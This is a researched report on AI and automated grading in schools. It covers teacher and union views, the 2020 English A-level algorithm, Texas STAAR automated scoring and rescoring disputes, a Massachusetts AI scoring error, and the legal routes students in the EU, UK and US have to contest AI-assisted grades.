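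AI can also save teachers time. About 8 in 10 teachers who use AI say it reduces their workload, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, although its examples are worksheets, quizzes and administrative work. KTVZ, an Oregon television station, reports Gallup's finding that 57 percent of teachers who use AI say it improves their grading and feedback. Both figures reflect teachers' own impressions, but their impression that feedback has improved shouldn't be dismissed. One teacher in the Colleague AI pilot said the AI's feedback "was better than mine".

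Swanson's tool gave his students feedback on daily work that he would otherwise have marked only as done or not done. It also required a rubric for every assignment, including small assignments that rarely have one. Students therefore knew in advance what he wanted, which limits the teacher's discretion as well as the AI's.

New teachers might gain the most from AI because they have less experience of what good work looks like at each level, but they may also be the least able to tell when the AI's standard is wrong. An AI draft score therefore seems safer when a new teacher also has marked examples from the same school, or a colleague who checks some of the grades.

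### Do teachers lose the skill?

Some of the trainees in Italy worried that AI would take away the human side of assessment, and researchers often warn of "deskilling", the loss of a skill through lack of use. The best-known field evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of doctors who used AI during colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before the doctors began using AI routinely, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without it. Afterward, they found them in 22.4 percent.

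Other researchers have challenged that result. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure didn't fall significantly. Even if the doctors lost some skill, looking for growths on a screen is very different from judging an essay. Whether AI makes teachers worse at grading is still an open question.

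Teachers could lose their knowledge of particular students sooner than their skill at grading. In one of the stories Han and colleagues collected, a professor tries to remember a student and realizes he has stopped noticing who is disengaged, because the system does it for him. The teacher in the Edutopia article says reading essays takes a lot of time but gives him a deep understanding of what his students need. A teacher who approves AI scores without reading the work loses that understanding immediately.

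### What unions and international bodies want

The International Task Force on Teachers for Education 2030, an alliance with its secretariat at UNESCO, wants governments to commit to AI that supports teachers without taking over their core responsibilities. In *Promoting and protecting teacher agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, it warns that teachers who hand over planning and feedback may lose essential skills, and that managers could use AI to monitor teachers punitively. It also wants teachers to fully understand how the AI reaches its decisions, which is a demanding standard because even the developers of LLMs can't fully explain a particular score.

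Unions disagree about how far to accept AI. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has 1.8 million members, has negotiated with technology companies. In September 2026, AFT and its New York City affiliate announced a standard with Microsoft. Under it, AI cannot make decisions without human oversight, and companies must explain in plain language how their tools work. School districts can add these terms to their Microsoft contracts and enforce them. Common Dreams, a news site, notes that the deal covers only Microsoft's products. In November, AFT (2026) announced a legally binding agreement on safety, privacy and transparency with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

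The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, takes a harder line in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026). It wants to keep AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks, and it gives local branches sample contract language and school committee resolutions. In New Zealand, a union's response to AI marking became the Otago Daily Times headline *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*.

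Other unions are trying to protect teachers through their employment contracts. Franklin (2026) reports in *Professor Claude?* that university unions in Pennsylvania were seeking protection against AI teachers and evaluators in September 2026. A toolkit from AFT (2026) offers model contract language on workload and on a right to audit AI systems. It also quotes an agreement that Eastern Illinois University will use generative AI to support employees' expertise, not replace it, and will not lay off union-represented staff as a direct result of AI.

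Protecting jobs doesn't by itself protect a teacher's judgment. A university could keep every instructor and still expect each to approve twice as many AI grades. "Human oversight" could mean rereading every essay or approving 120 scores in ten minutes. Limits on the number of students per teacher, or paid time for checking, would be easier to enforce than a general promise that a human will decide. A right to audit an AI grader could also help teachers show that it was unfair, but only if they could test it on their own students' work and had time to do so.

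## What happened when automated scoring was used across school systems?

Three school systems have had to correct or defend large numbers of automated scores, and teachers in those systems could not fix wrong scores themselves. In England in 2020, the government abandoned a statistical model for setting A-level grades four days after students received their results. In Texas, human rescoring raised more than 13,300 reading scores in 2026, though humans had given many of the original scores. In Massachusetts, about 1,400 wrongly scored essays were discovered in 2025 after a teacher noticed that some scores looked wrong. These cases offer little direct evidence of bias against particular groups, but students could get corrections much more easily in some systems than in others.

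### How England's model set A-level grades

Many students in England take A-level exams at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. On 18 March 2020, the education secretary announced that the summer's exams would be cancelled because of the pandemic, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report by the exams regulator Ofqual. Students would instead get the grade they would most likely have achieved.

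For each subject, schools submitted a proposed grade for every student and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) describes the proposed grades as schools' best judgment of how candidates would have done. Ofqual worried that these judgments would be too generous overall and would differ from school to school, so it used a statistical model to bring the results into line with earlier years. The model did not use machine learning, and no software read any student's work.

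Ofqual called its method the direct centre-level performance approach, "centre" being the official word for a school or college. For a large class, it worked roughly as follows. The model began with the grades that the school's students had earned in that subject in recent years. It then compared the earlier exam results of this year's students with those of past students, and raised or lowered the expected grades accordingly. In simplified form, for each grade:

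expected share = past share + (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

The model based its predictions on the national relationship between students' earlier exam results and their A-level grades. It then assigned the resulting set of grades to the students in each class in the order of the teacher's ranking. Ofqual also adjusted the grade boundaries to keep the national results close to those of earlier years. In large classes, the model did not use the grades that teachers had proposed.

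In this invented example, a chemistry class has 20 students at a school with low past results. Overall, this year's students did as well on their earlier exams as past students did on theirs.

| Grade | Past share | Students who get it this year |
|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 0 |
| A | 5% | 1 |
| B | 20% | 4 |
| C | 40% | 8 |
| D | 25% | 5 |
| E | 10% | 2 |

Maya is the best chemist the school has had in years. Her teacher proposes an A* and ranks her first, but the school has been allocated no A* grades, so she gets an A. The student ranked second gets a B, even if he would have earned an A in an exam. At a school where 30 percent of past students earned an A*, the top six students in a class of 20 would get one.

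Maya's own excellent record helps her only a little. If her earlier results give her a 40 percent chance of an A*, and past students at the school had almost no chance, the expected share of A* grades in her class of 20 rises by 0.4 ÷ 20, or 2 percentage points. One student is 5 percent of the class, so if the model rounds to whole students, the class still gets no A*.

A teacher's bias could also affect the result through the ranking. If a teacher ranked immigrant students a few places too low, the model could not detect the error, and those students would get the grades assigned to the lower places.

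### Why small classes did better

This method doesn't work for a class of four, because each student is a quarter of the class and one unusually good or bad year would dominate the past results. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' proposed grades for the smallest classes and combined them with the model's results for somewhat larger ones. This was statistically reasonable, but it meant that students in small classes benefited more from their teachers' generous grading.

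Small classes are more common at private schools and in subjects such as Latin and music. The share of top grades rose more at private schools than at state comprehensives, the ordinary non-selective schools, and class size was probably one reason. The rule gave an advantage to students whose parents could pay for small classes, even though it didn't mention money.

In its own equality analysis, Ofqual compared the gaps between groups, by characteristics such as ethnicity, sex and deprivation, with the gaps in earlier years, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. A model built to reproduce past results should also reproduce past gaps, so the comparison could show whether the gaps had changed but not whether they were fair. Group averages also hide cases like Maya's. If the model marks one poor student at a weak school down and another up by the same amount, the average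 for poor students doesn't change, but the first student may have lost a university place.

Students received their grades on 13 August and protested. The decision to award the teachers' grades instead of the model's came on 17 August, according to a notice added to *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020), which had explained the arrangements to schools. Students kept the model's grade if it was higher than their teacher's, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

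The reversal helped students like Maya, but it also meant that the teachers' proposed grades, including any bias in them, decided the results. Schools that had proposed strict grades now had worse results than equally good schools that had been generous.

### Which answers get a human scorer in Texas

The Texas system scores what students write, unlike the English model. Texas students take the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) from third grade onward. The results help determine each school's A-to-F rating, and the state can replace a district's elected school board after repeated low ratings.

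Since the 2022–23 school year, Texas law has limited multiple-choice questions to 75 percent of the points on state tests, so students write far more. In 2024 they gave about 15.8 million written answers, which the state had to grade and report within 21 days, according to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals' *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* (2025). The Texas Education Agency (TEA), which runs the tests, began using an automated scoring engine in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers earlier in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, which would save $15 million to $20 million a year.

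The Texas Education Agency trains the scoring engine on human-scored answers from a trial run of each question, according to its *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). The engine must then agree with human scorers as often as they agree with each other. Its scores must also have a similar spread to theirs, which should limit score compression.

During the real test, the engine scores every answer written in English. At least 25 percent of those answers then go to a human, whose score replaces the engine's. The answers sent to a human include those that the engine places near the border between two scores, those with vocabulary that was not in its training data, and a random sample. The Texas Tribune reports that answers with a lot of slang or words from another language should also go to a human. People score everything on the Spanish version of the test.

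These rules partly protect bilingual students, whose writing an engine might misjudge. But an essay entirely in English, with a few missing articles and odd prepositions, might not look unusual enough to trigger them. Other states use fewer human scorers. In New Jersey, machines alone scored about 90 percent of state test essays in one recent year, according to a state spokesperson cited by ClassCloud, an education company's newsletter.

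### The dispute over zeros

Many Texas students got no points at all for their essays once the engine arrived. The teachers' union Texas AFT says that roughly 8 in 10 essays on the high school English II test scored zero in the fall of 2023, compared with about a quarter that spring, when people had scored them all. Spring tests are easier to compare with each other, and the Texas Education Agency's *STAAR RLA Content Development Update 2024-2025* gives these figures:

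| Test | Zeros in spring 2023 (humans only) | Zeros in spring 2024 (engine and humans) |
|---|---|---|
| English I | 25% | 40% |
| English II | 25% | 31% |

TEA explained the fall results by saying that most students who take the test in December have already failed it once, so they are likely to write weaker essays. That probably accounts for much of the difference, but not for the "drastic increase" in zeros that the superintendent reported in Lewisville, near Dallas, where some high school students take the test for the first time in December.

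TEA also pointed to its new rubric. Under the old one, almost any real attempt earned some points, but under the new one an essay can get a zero if it is off topic or has no evidence. This can explain why December 2023 had more zeros than December 2022, but not the rise from spring 2023 to spring 2024, because the human scorers were already using the new rubric in spring 2023.

TEA attributed the spring rise to some essay questions being harder than others. It noted that overall results had stayed fairly steady, with 74 percent of students reaching the "approaches grade level" standard in English II both years, though the figure for English I fell from 71 to 67 percent. This is weak evidence either way, since the essay is only part of the test. Comparing human and engine scores on the same random sample of 2024 essays would be far more informative, and TEA's process generates such a sample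 every time.

The Texas Education Agency (TEA) gave limited help to districts that wanted to look into the first batch of zeros. In a March 2024 letter, *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), it let each district's testing coordinator make an appointment to view the essays that had scored zero. TEA wanted to reuse the questions, so at these appointments it would not discuss the scoring, explain the rubric or accept requests for a new score.

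### What rescoring can and can't show

A district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. Requests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, Menchaca reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026).

| | Reading tests sent for rescoring | Share raised |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | 21,620 | 28% (by late July) |
| Texas, 2026 | 64,489 | about 21% |
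| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas, 2026 | more than 5,100 | 34% |

The 2025 figures come from the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The 2026 figures for Dallas come from Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes Menchaca's article.

The figures don't show that the engine gets a fifth to a third of scores wrong, because districts mostly send in tests that they expect to go up, and rescoring can't lower a score. If a second scorer would have raised 25 percent of the essays and lowered another 25 percent, the first scores would have been right on average, yet the state would report that 25 percent went up and none went down.

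The Texas Education Agency points out that scores changed for less than 0.5 percent of all written reading answers, a figure that appears in San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). But nobody rescored most of the other 99.5 percent, so the figure doesn't show whether those scores contain many errors or very few.

The raised scores also don't show that the engine is worse than people. Of the scores raised in 2026, the engine had originally given 58 percent and humans 42 percent. Because the engine's score is the one used for about three-quarters of all answers, human-scored answers were roughly twice as likely to be raised. This doesn't prove that the humans were worse, because they get the borderline and unusual answers, on which any two scorers are more likely to disagree.

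In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent came back with higher scores. Nearly 40 percent of the students gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across the state, about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted received higher scores, compared with 28 percent for all grades. Careful selection by districts could explain some of these increases, but districts were probably not that much better at selecting third-grade tests. Something probably went wrong with the original scoring that year, whether by the engine, the human scorers or both.

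A group of districts had already sued in 2024 to stop the state from using the results to rate schools, partly because of the scoring engine. The appeals court rejected their case in July 2025. The state's testing experts had defended automated scoring in detail, while the districts offered only administrators' doubts about surprising results. The court observed that rescoring can reveal whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is true of any single essay, but if human scorers who didn't know the first score consistently gave higher scores to a random sample of essays, it would be good evidence that the engine was too harsh.

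None of these totals are broken down by race, family income or language, so they can't show a conditional group gap. In September 2026 Texas gave about 27,200 students extra credit on their reading tests for reasons unrelated to the engine. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, explains that the credit came from an annual review of questions that students answer with a word or short phrase, which the engine doesn't score.

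### The price of a second look

A wrong score can have large consequences for a student. In 2025 Dallas submitted tests from 59 students at Thomas Jefferson High School for rescoring, and 22 received higher scores. Seven of those students went from failing the English test to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in an athletics class with the basketball team.

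Parents can't request rescoring themselves; district staff have to do it. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* states that the district pays $50 if the score doesn't improve. At that price, the 65 percent of Dallas's 2025 requests that didn't raise a score would have cost about $176,000. The principal of Thomas Jefferson, where most students come from low-income families, thought few parents there would risk $50 and was grateful that the district took that risk.

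More than 250 districts and charter networks in Texas took the risk of requesting rescoring in 2026, but the state has about 1,200 districts. Two students with the same wrong score can therefore end up with different results if only one student's district has the money and staff to challenge it. Paying for rescoring may not be enough to correct a school's rating. Arlington spent more than $200,000 on human rescoring, according to The Dallas Express, and then blamed an error by the state for leaving several schools' ratings too low. After the district appealed, the state raised the letter ratings of six schools, according to CBS News' *Dozens of Arlington ISD campuses get improved ratings after appeal to TEA*.

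Texas has since made some rescoring automatic and free. A 2025 law requires this for certain tests from the 2027–28 school year, but the Texas Education Agency started in December 2025. Its *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* explains that people now rescore the essay of any student who is one point short of the next level. One district told the Tribune that it then used its own rescoring requests for students who were two points short.

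The same law may make human scoring harder. From 2027–28, districts must get results within two business days after the testing period ends, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Overview of House Bill 8* (2025). Students will take the writing section in April and the rest of the test in May, which should leave some extra time to score the essays.

### The teacher who noticed in Massachusetts

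In Massachusetts, a contractor, Cognia, uses AI to score essays on the state tests, called MCAS. The state admitted that the AI had made mistakes. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays had the wrong score, which the state's education department blamed on a temporary technical problem.

The department said this affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly 10 per district, so either the average is wrong or the department was counting something else.

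According to ClassCloud, a third-grade teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell caught the errors. The teacher noticed them in mid-July 2025, while districts were checking their preliminary results. Lowell's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, then read three of the essays. She thought one score was off by one point and another by two, and she gave the third essay, which had received a zero out of seven, a six, according to a summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The scoring guide in Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* gives essays in grades 3 to 5 up to four points for ideas and three for grammar and spelling, so this child had received nothing for either.

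Cognia investigated, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others. The problem was resolved by early August, before the state published its final results. But random checks are not very good at finding errors this rare. If 1,400 of 750,000 essays are wrong, a random batch of 100 has a 17 percent chance of containing at least one of them. A batch of 1,000 has an 85 percent chance, but a single odd score among 1,000 could easily pass for ordinary disagreement between scorers. A teacher who knows a child can write a decent essay is much more likely to question a zero.

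What the AI had done wrong is less clear. ClassCloud says that Crocker-Roberge later reviewed nearly 1,000 essays and found points taken off for no good reason, including from students who quoted the reading passage without quotation marks. That sounds more like a recurring scoring error than a temporary fault. If so, smaller errors may have gone uncorrected, because a teacher would be less likely to report a four that should have been a five.

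### What teachers could see and change

| | England, 2020 | Texas, since 2023 | Massachusetts, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could the teacher see? | The proposed grades and ranking, but not the model's grades until results came out | Spring essays and their scores, after the results; for December 2023, district coordinators could view only the zeros | Essays and preliminary scores |
| What could the teacher change? | Nothing after sending in the grades and ranking | Nothing | Nothing |
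| Who had to act or pay? | The school had to appeal, until the government replaced the grades for everyone | The district asks, and pays $50 if the score doesn't rise | The teacher and district reported the errors, and the contractor rescored essays across the state |

Teachers had the most information in Massachusetts and Texas, because they could compare a score with the essay. Teachers in England couldn't do this because there was no exam paper to read. A teacher could say that Maya deserved an A*, but the teacher had already said so once, and the model was designed to give more weight to the school's past results than to the teacher's judgment.

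In all three systems, teachers could not correct a score themselves, although they can when reviewing an AI's suggestion in the classroom. There are good reasons for this restriction, since teachers whose schools are rated on the results have an incentive to raise scores, and a state test should use the same standard everywhere. But it makes the process for getting a score corrected much more important.

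Massachusetts had the best way of correcting scoring errors, at least for a fault that affected many essays. One teacher's report led the contractor to look for the same problem elsewhere, so students benefited even if nobody in their own district had noticed it. In Texas, a successful request normally corrects one student's test. Automatic rescoring now covers students one point short of the next level, but if a child wrongly gets a zero and ends up five points short, someone in the district still has to read the essay and decide that a request is worth risking $50.

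## Can a student challenge a grade that AI helped to set?

Students can usually ask a school to review a grade, but they seldom have a legal right to a new assessment by someone who hasn't seen the AI's score. The European Union's rules come closest to granting one, though the main rules for AI grading don't apply until December 2027. In the United Kingdom, AI marking could weaken the strong defense that universities have against complaints about marks. American students can sue over intentional discrimination, but federal law offers them little recourse if an AI grader's bias is unintentional.

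Suppose a student, Sofia, gets 38 on her final history essay, two points below the pass mark. An AI grader proposed the 38 and her teacher approved it. To challenge the grade, she first has to know that AI was involved. The student at Southern New Hampshire University learned this only because her professor posted a chat by mistake. Sofia also needs reasons she can check. If she is told she ignored the economic causes of the war, she can point to the paragraph that covers them. The reviewer should mark the essay without seeing the 38, which could anchor the new mark. And someone must have the power to change the grade and undo its consequences, such as a lost place in next year's course.

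The reasons an LLM gives for a score may not be what produced it. Williamson (2026) notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, that the techniques for explaining such models can also mislead. This is less of a problem for Sofia's appeal, because if the comment is wrong about her essay, she has a good case whatever produced the 38.

### Which AI graders the EU treats as high-risk

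The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows high-risk AI but attaches conditions to it. In education, the high-risk uses are deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a student should receive, and detecting cheating during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain that evaluating learning outcomes means assessment that counts toward a grade or qualification. They give examples on both sides of the line:

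| What the AI does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests or assignments that count | Yes |
| Writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher later uses to set grades | Yes |
| Gives feedback on pronunciation that never affects a grade | No |
| Averages grades that the teacher has already given | No |
| Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's past grading for a person to investigate | No |

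Under the draft guidelines, an AI grader is still high-risk if a teacher reviews its grades, because a company can't avoid the rules just by requiring human involvement. The exemption for AI that only does preparatory work for a human assessment doesn't cover AI that recommends a result in a particular case. Sofia's 38 was such a recommendation, so the software that proposed it would be high-risk.

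It is less clear whether an AI that checks the teacher's grades afterward is exempt. Under the exemption for finding unusual patterns, software may compare a teacher's completed grading with earlier decisions, but it may not propose a new assessment. Olivos and colleagues suggest having AI score every exam and the instructor reread those where the two scores differ widely. This method might not qualify, because the AI makes its own assessment of each exam.

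The European Commission gives software that checks homework for plagiarism as an example of a system that isn't high-risk, because the work wasn't done during a test. The same reasoning would probably keep software that estimates whether AI wrote a homework essay out of the high-risk category, even though a false accusation can harm a student more than a harsh score.

Ordinary chatbots raise another problem because the classification depends on the purpose the company intended, and a company that sells a general chatbot may not intend it for grading. Article 25 of the Act partly solves this by giving a provider's legal duties to anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A school that sets up a chatbot as its official grading tool may well have done this, but it is much less certain that one teacher has done so by pasting in 30 essays.

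### What the AI Act will require, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse a result. The design should also help them remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what the AI produces. Under Article 26, the school must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell students that it is using such a system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

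These duties would help Sofia find out about the AI, but they don't guarantee that her teacher read the essay carefully. A teacher who knows about automation bias can still leave a wrong score in place, just as the Greek teachers accepted the AI's mistakes even though they distrusted AI grading.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, so Sofia could ask the school to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Failing a final course would probably be significant enough, but a poor mark on a weekly quiz probably wouldn't. The article doesn't entitle her to a new mark, so the explanation would mainly be useful as evidence in an ordinary appeal.

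She would have to wait for most of this, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses to December 2, 2027. The National Law Review confirms that the delay includes education, where the rules were originally due to apply on August 2, 2026. The Act will cover systems already on the market by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterward. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include many state schools, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private school that keeps an old AI grader unchanged might never have to follow the new rules.

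The amendment didn't explicitly postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But that right covers only decisions that use high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A student who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a dispute over whether it had any effect yet.

### What a credit score has to do with a grade

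European data-protection law already applies. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. Sofia can therefore ask for a copy of the comments on her essay. The same reasoning should cover the AI's comments and proposed score if the school has kept them.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Schools where teachers review the AI's grades would reply that the teacher made the decision.

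SCHUFA, a German company that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts, made a similar argument about loans. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It gave her the score and a general outline of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its business partners made the decisions. The CJEU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that the score itself counted as an automated decision, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

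Whether the ruling covers a teacher who nearly always accepts the AI's score depends on why the teacher accepts it. Suppose two teachers each change only one of 120 proposed scores. The first gets through them all in ten minutes, or five seconds per essay. The second reads every essay and writes down a grade before looking at the AI's. Only the first teacher lets the AI's score determine the grade. The SCHUFA ruling rested on a factual finding about how strongly banks relied on the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Sofia would need similar evidence, such as a log of how long her teacher had the essay open.

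The comparison with SCHUFA is imperfect. The CJEU worried that a separate credit agency could escape the rules by leaving the final step to a bank, which usually couldn't explain the score. A school normally uses grading software on its own behalf, so it is responsible for both the score and the grade, and there is less room to escape the rules. But if the school can't explain a proprietary score, Sofia is in much the same position as the woman who wanted the loan.

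The five-second teacher's grade would probably fall under Article 22 if it had serious consequences, though the CJEU hasn't ruled on a case like this. A grade affected by ordinary anchoring, as in the Greek experiment, probably wouldn't, because an AI's score can influence a grade a good deal without determining it.

If Article 22 does apply, the school needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, national law authorizes it, or the student explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis when refusing might annoy the person who sets the grade. The GDPR's introductory text also says that such decisions should not be made about children. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the student can ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the decision. But the article doesn't require the reviewer to mark the essay without seeing the first score, so the review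 could repeat the original mistake.

Trade secrecy is now a weaker reason to withhold an explanation than it was when SCHUFA relied on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to an understandable explanation of how their data led to the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must let the regulator or court weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's rights.

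### Academic judgment in British universities

British universities can reject most complaints about marks on the grounds of academic judgment. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, can't consider matters of academic judgment, and courts have also been unwilling to decide what mark a student deserves. These limits make sense because a judge is unlikely to know better than a historian whether an essay on the Thirty Years' War deserves a 38 or a 42, and universities would struggle to finalise marks if every disappointed student could dispute them.

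In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), Jim Dickinson argues that AI could weaken this protection. The OIA defines academic judgment as a judgment about a matter on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. Dickinson concludes that a student can't dispute the expert's view but can ask whether an expert formed one. The OIA can investigate who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

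A lecturer who reads and approves the AI's proposal should count as having formed a view if they also read the essay. That argument is much less convincing if the university adopted AI to save time and gave the lecturer no time to read. Dickinson cites Ofqual's working paper for the point that the efficiency gain disappears if a person properly reviews every answer.

The OIA has dealt with one similar case, published in July 2025, in which an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA thought it reasonable to trust the marker's account over a detection tool. The case doesn't settle what would happen if a university admitted that AI had proposed the mark. Dickinson's argument seems sound, but a student who won with it would probably get a new marker rather than a higher mark.

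### Exam boards and automated decisions in the UK

Students taking GCSEs, A-levels and other regulated qualifications have a clearer rule to rely on. Ofqual (2024) says it told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, because marking requires human judgment and AI marks could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain. The rule rests partly on how Ofqual defines an assessor. According to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, the definition is "a person", and this also applies when a school marks the assessment itself.

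Ofqual hasn't softened this position as AI has improved. Ofqual (2026) said in January that AI was promising for checking human marking and training markers but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual's approach stayed the same when it revised its policy in July, according to the regulator's statement in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

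A student whose exam was marked only by an AI would therefore have a strong complaint. The complaint is harder to judge when an examiner approved a mark that an AI proposed. Williamson writes that AI may not be the primary marker either, but that how much human involvement is enough is a "key regulatory question". The usual appeal might not help much, because reviewers of GCSE and A-level marking check whether the original mark was reasonable and don't re-mark the paper. An AI mark that is two points too low could easily pass. Ofqual's rules also don't cover schoolwork that isn't part of a qualification.

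The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. The old rule banned significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a few exceptions. The new one generally allows them unless they rely on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. The organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". That wording would help Sofia argue that five seconds isn't meaningful involvement. Winning that argument would give her those safeguards, but it wouldn't make the AI grade unlawful.

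### Discrimination law in the United States

American students rely mostly on laws much older than AI grading. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, which include nearly all public schools and most universities. Title IX does the same for sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act does so for disability.

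The main obstacle is proving intent. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, not for practices that have unequal effects. An AI grader that marks down non-native phrasing could hurt many immigrant students without anyone intending it. Even a school that knew about this harm might escape liability, since courts generally ask whether it acted because of the harm to the group or only despite it.

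A student would have a better case if the school's system had included her race in the AI grader's prompt, as the Stanford experiment did, and her grade had changed as a result. She could then argue that the school had treated her differently because of her race, though she would still have to find out what was in the prompt. Disabled students may also have an easier route, because they can ask for reasonable accommodations without proving anything about a group. A student with dyslexia could ask that spelling not count in a history essay, and complain if the AI grader did not apply the accommodation.

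Federal agencies can investigate unequal effects where their own regulations ban them, but the government has retreated from such cases. In April 2025 the president directed agencies by executive order to give these cases low priority, and that December the Justice Department removed the ban from its Title VI regulations. The Education Department's guidance on AI has also changed emphasis. In November 2024 its civil rights office published examples of how schools' use of AI could be discriminatory. In July 2025, under a new administration, the department told schools how they could spend federal grants on AI and urged them to use it responsibly. Neither document gave students a right to appeal an AI grade.

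State law sometimes offers more. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 lets people sue local government bodies over practices that have unequal effects by race, national origin or gender. Rules about AI grading tend to be narrower. Texas lets districts request human rescoring of state tests, but not of classroom grades. Ohio required every school district to adopt an AI policy by July 2026, but that requirement does not by itself give students a way to appeal. New York City's ban on AI grading is only a city rule, but it may be more useful to a student than the Texas or Ohio rules, because she would not have to prove that her grade was wrong before complaining that a teacher had broken the ban.

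American courts also defer to teachers' academic judgment. In *Regents of the University of Michigan v. Ewing* (1985), the Supreme Court said that judges should not override an academic decision unless it departs so far from accepted norms that the people responsible "did not actually exercise professional judgment". Dickinson's argument about British universities is similar. A professor who never read an essay might not meet even this lenient standard.

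The federal privacy law for schools, FERPA, lets students or their parents inspect education records and request corrections, but not dispute the judgment behind a grade. Sofia could use it to correct a 38 that her teacher had meant to enter as an 83, but not to contest a low grade she got because the AI undervalued her argument.

### Proving a gap that no single grade reveals

Suppose an AI grader marks non-native writers an average of 1 point out of 100 too low, which is about the size of the smallest group gaps that researchers have measured, and its individual errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 points. About 60 percent of non-native writers' essays would get too low a mark, compared with 50 percent of native writers' essays. If Sofia is a non-native writer and proves that her essay deserved a 41, she has proved an error but not bias, since the AI makes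 the same kind of error almost as often for native writers.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1-point gap, a researcher would need about 250 essays from each group:

2 × (2.8 × 4 ÷ 1)² ≈ 250

where 2.8 combines the usual threshold for significance with the 80 percent chance of reaching it. Sofia has one essay, and privacy law normally prevents her from seeing her classmates' work.

A student is usually better off arguing that her own grade was wrong. If her essay meets the rubric's standard for a pass, a fair reviewer can raise the mark without deciding whether the AI is biased. But the same grader continues to mark everyone else, and students who don't complain keep their wrong grades.

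European law makes group claims somewhat easier. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, which covers education, a person who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the other side. The CJEU had already applied a similar idea to an opaque pay system in the 1989 *Danfoss* case, though the workers still had to show that women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees. A student would need similar figures for grades.

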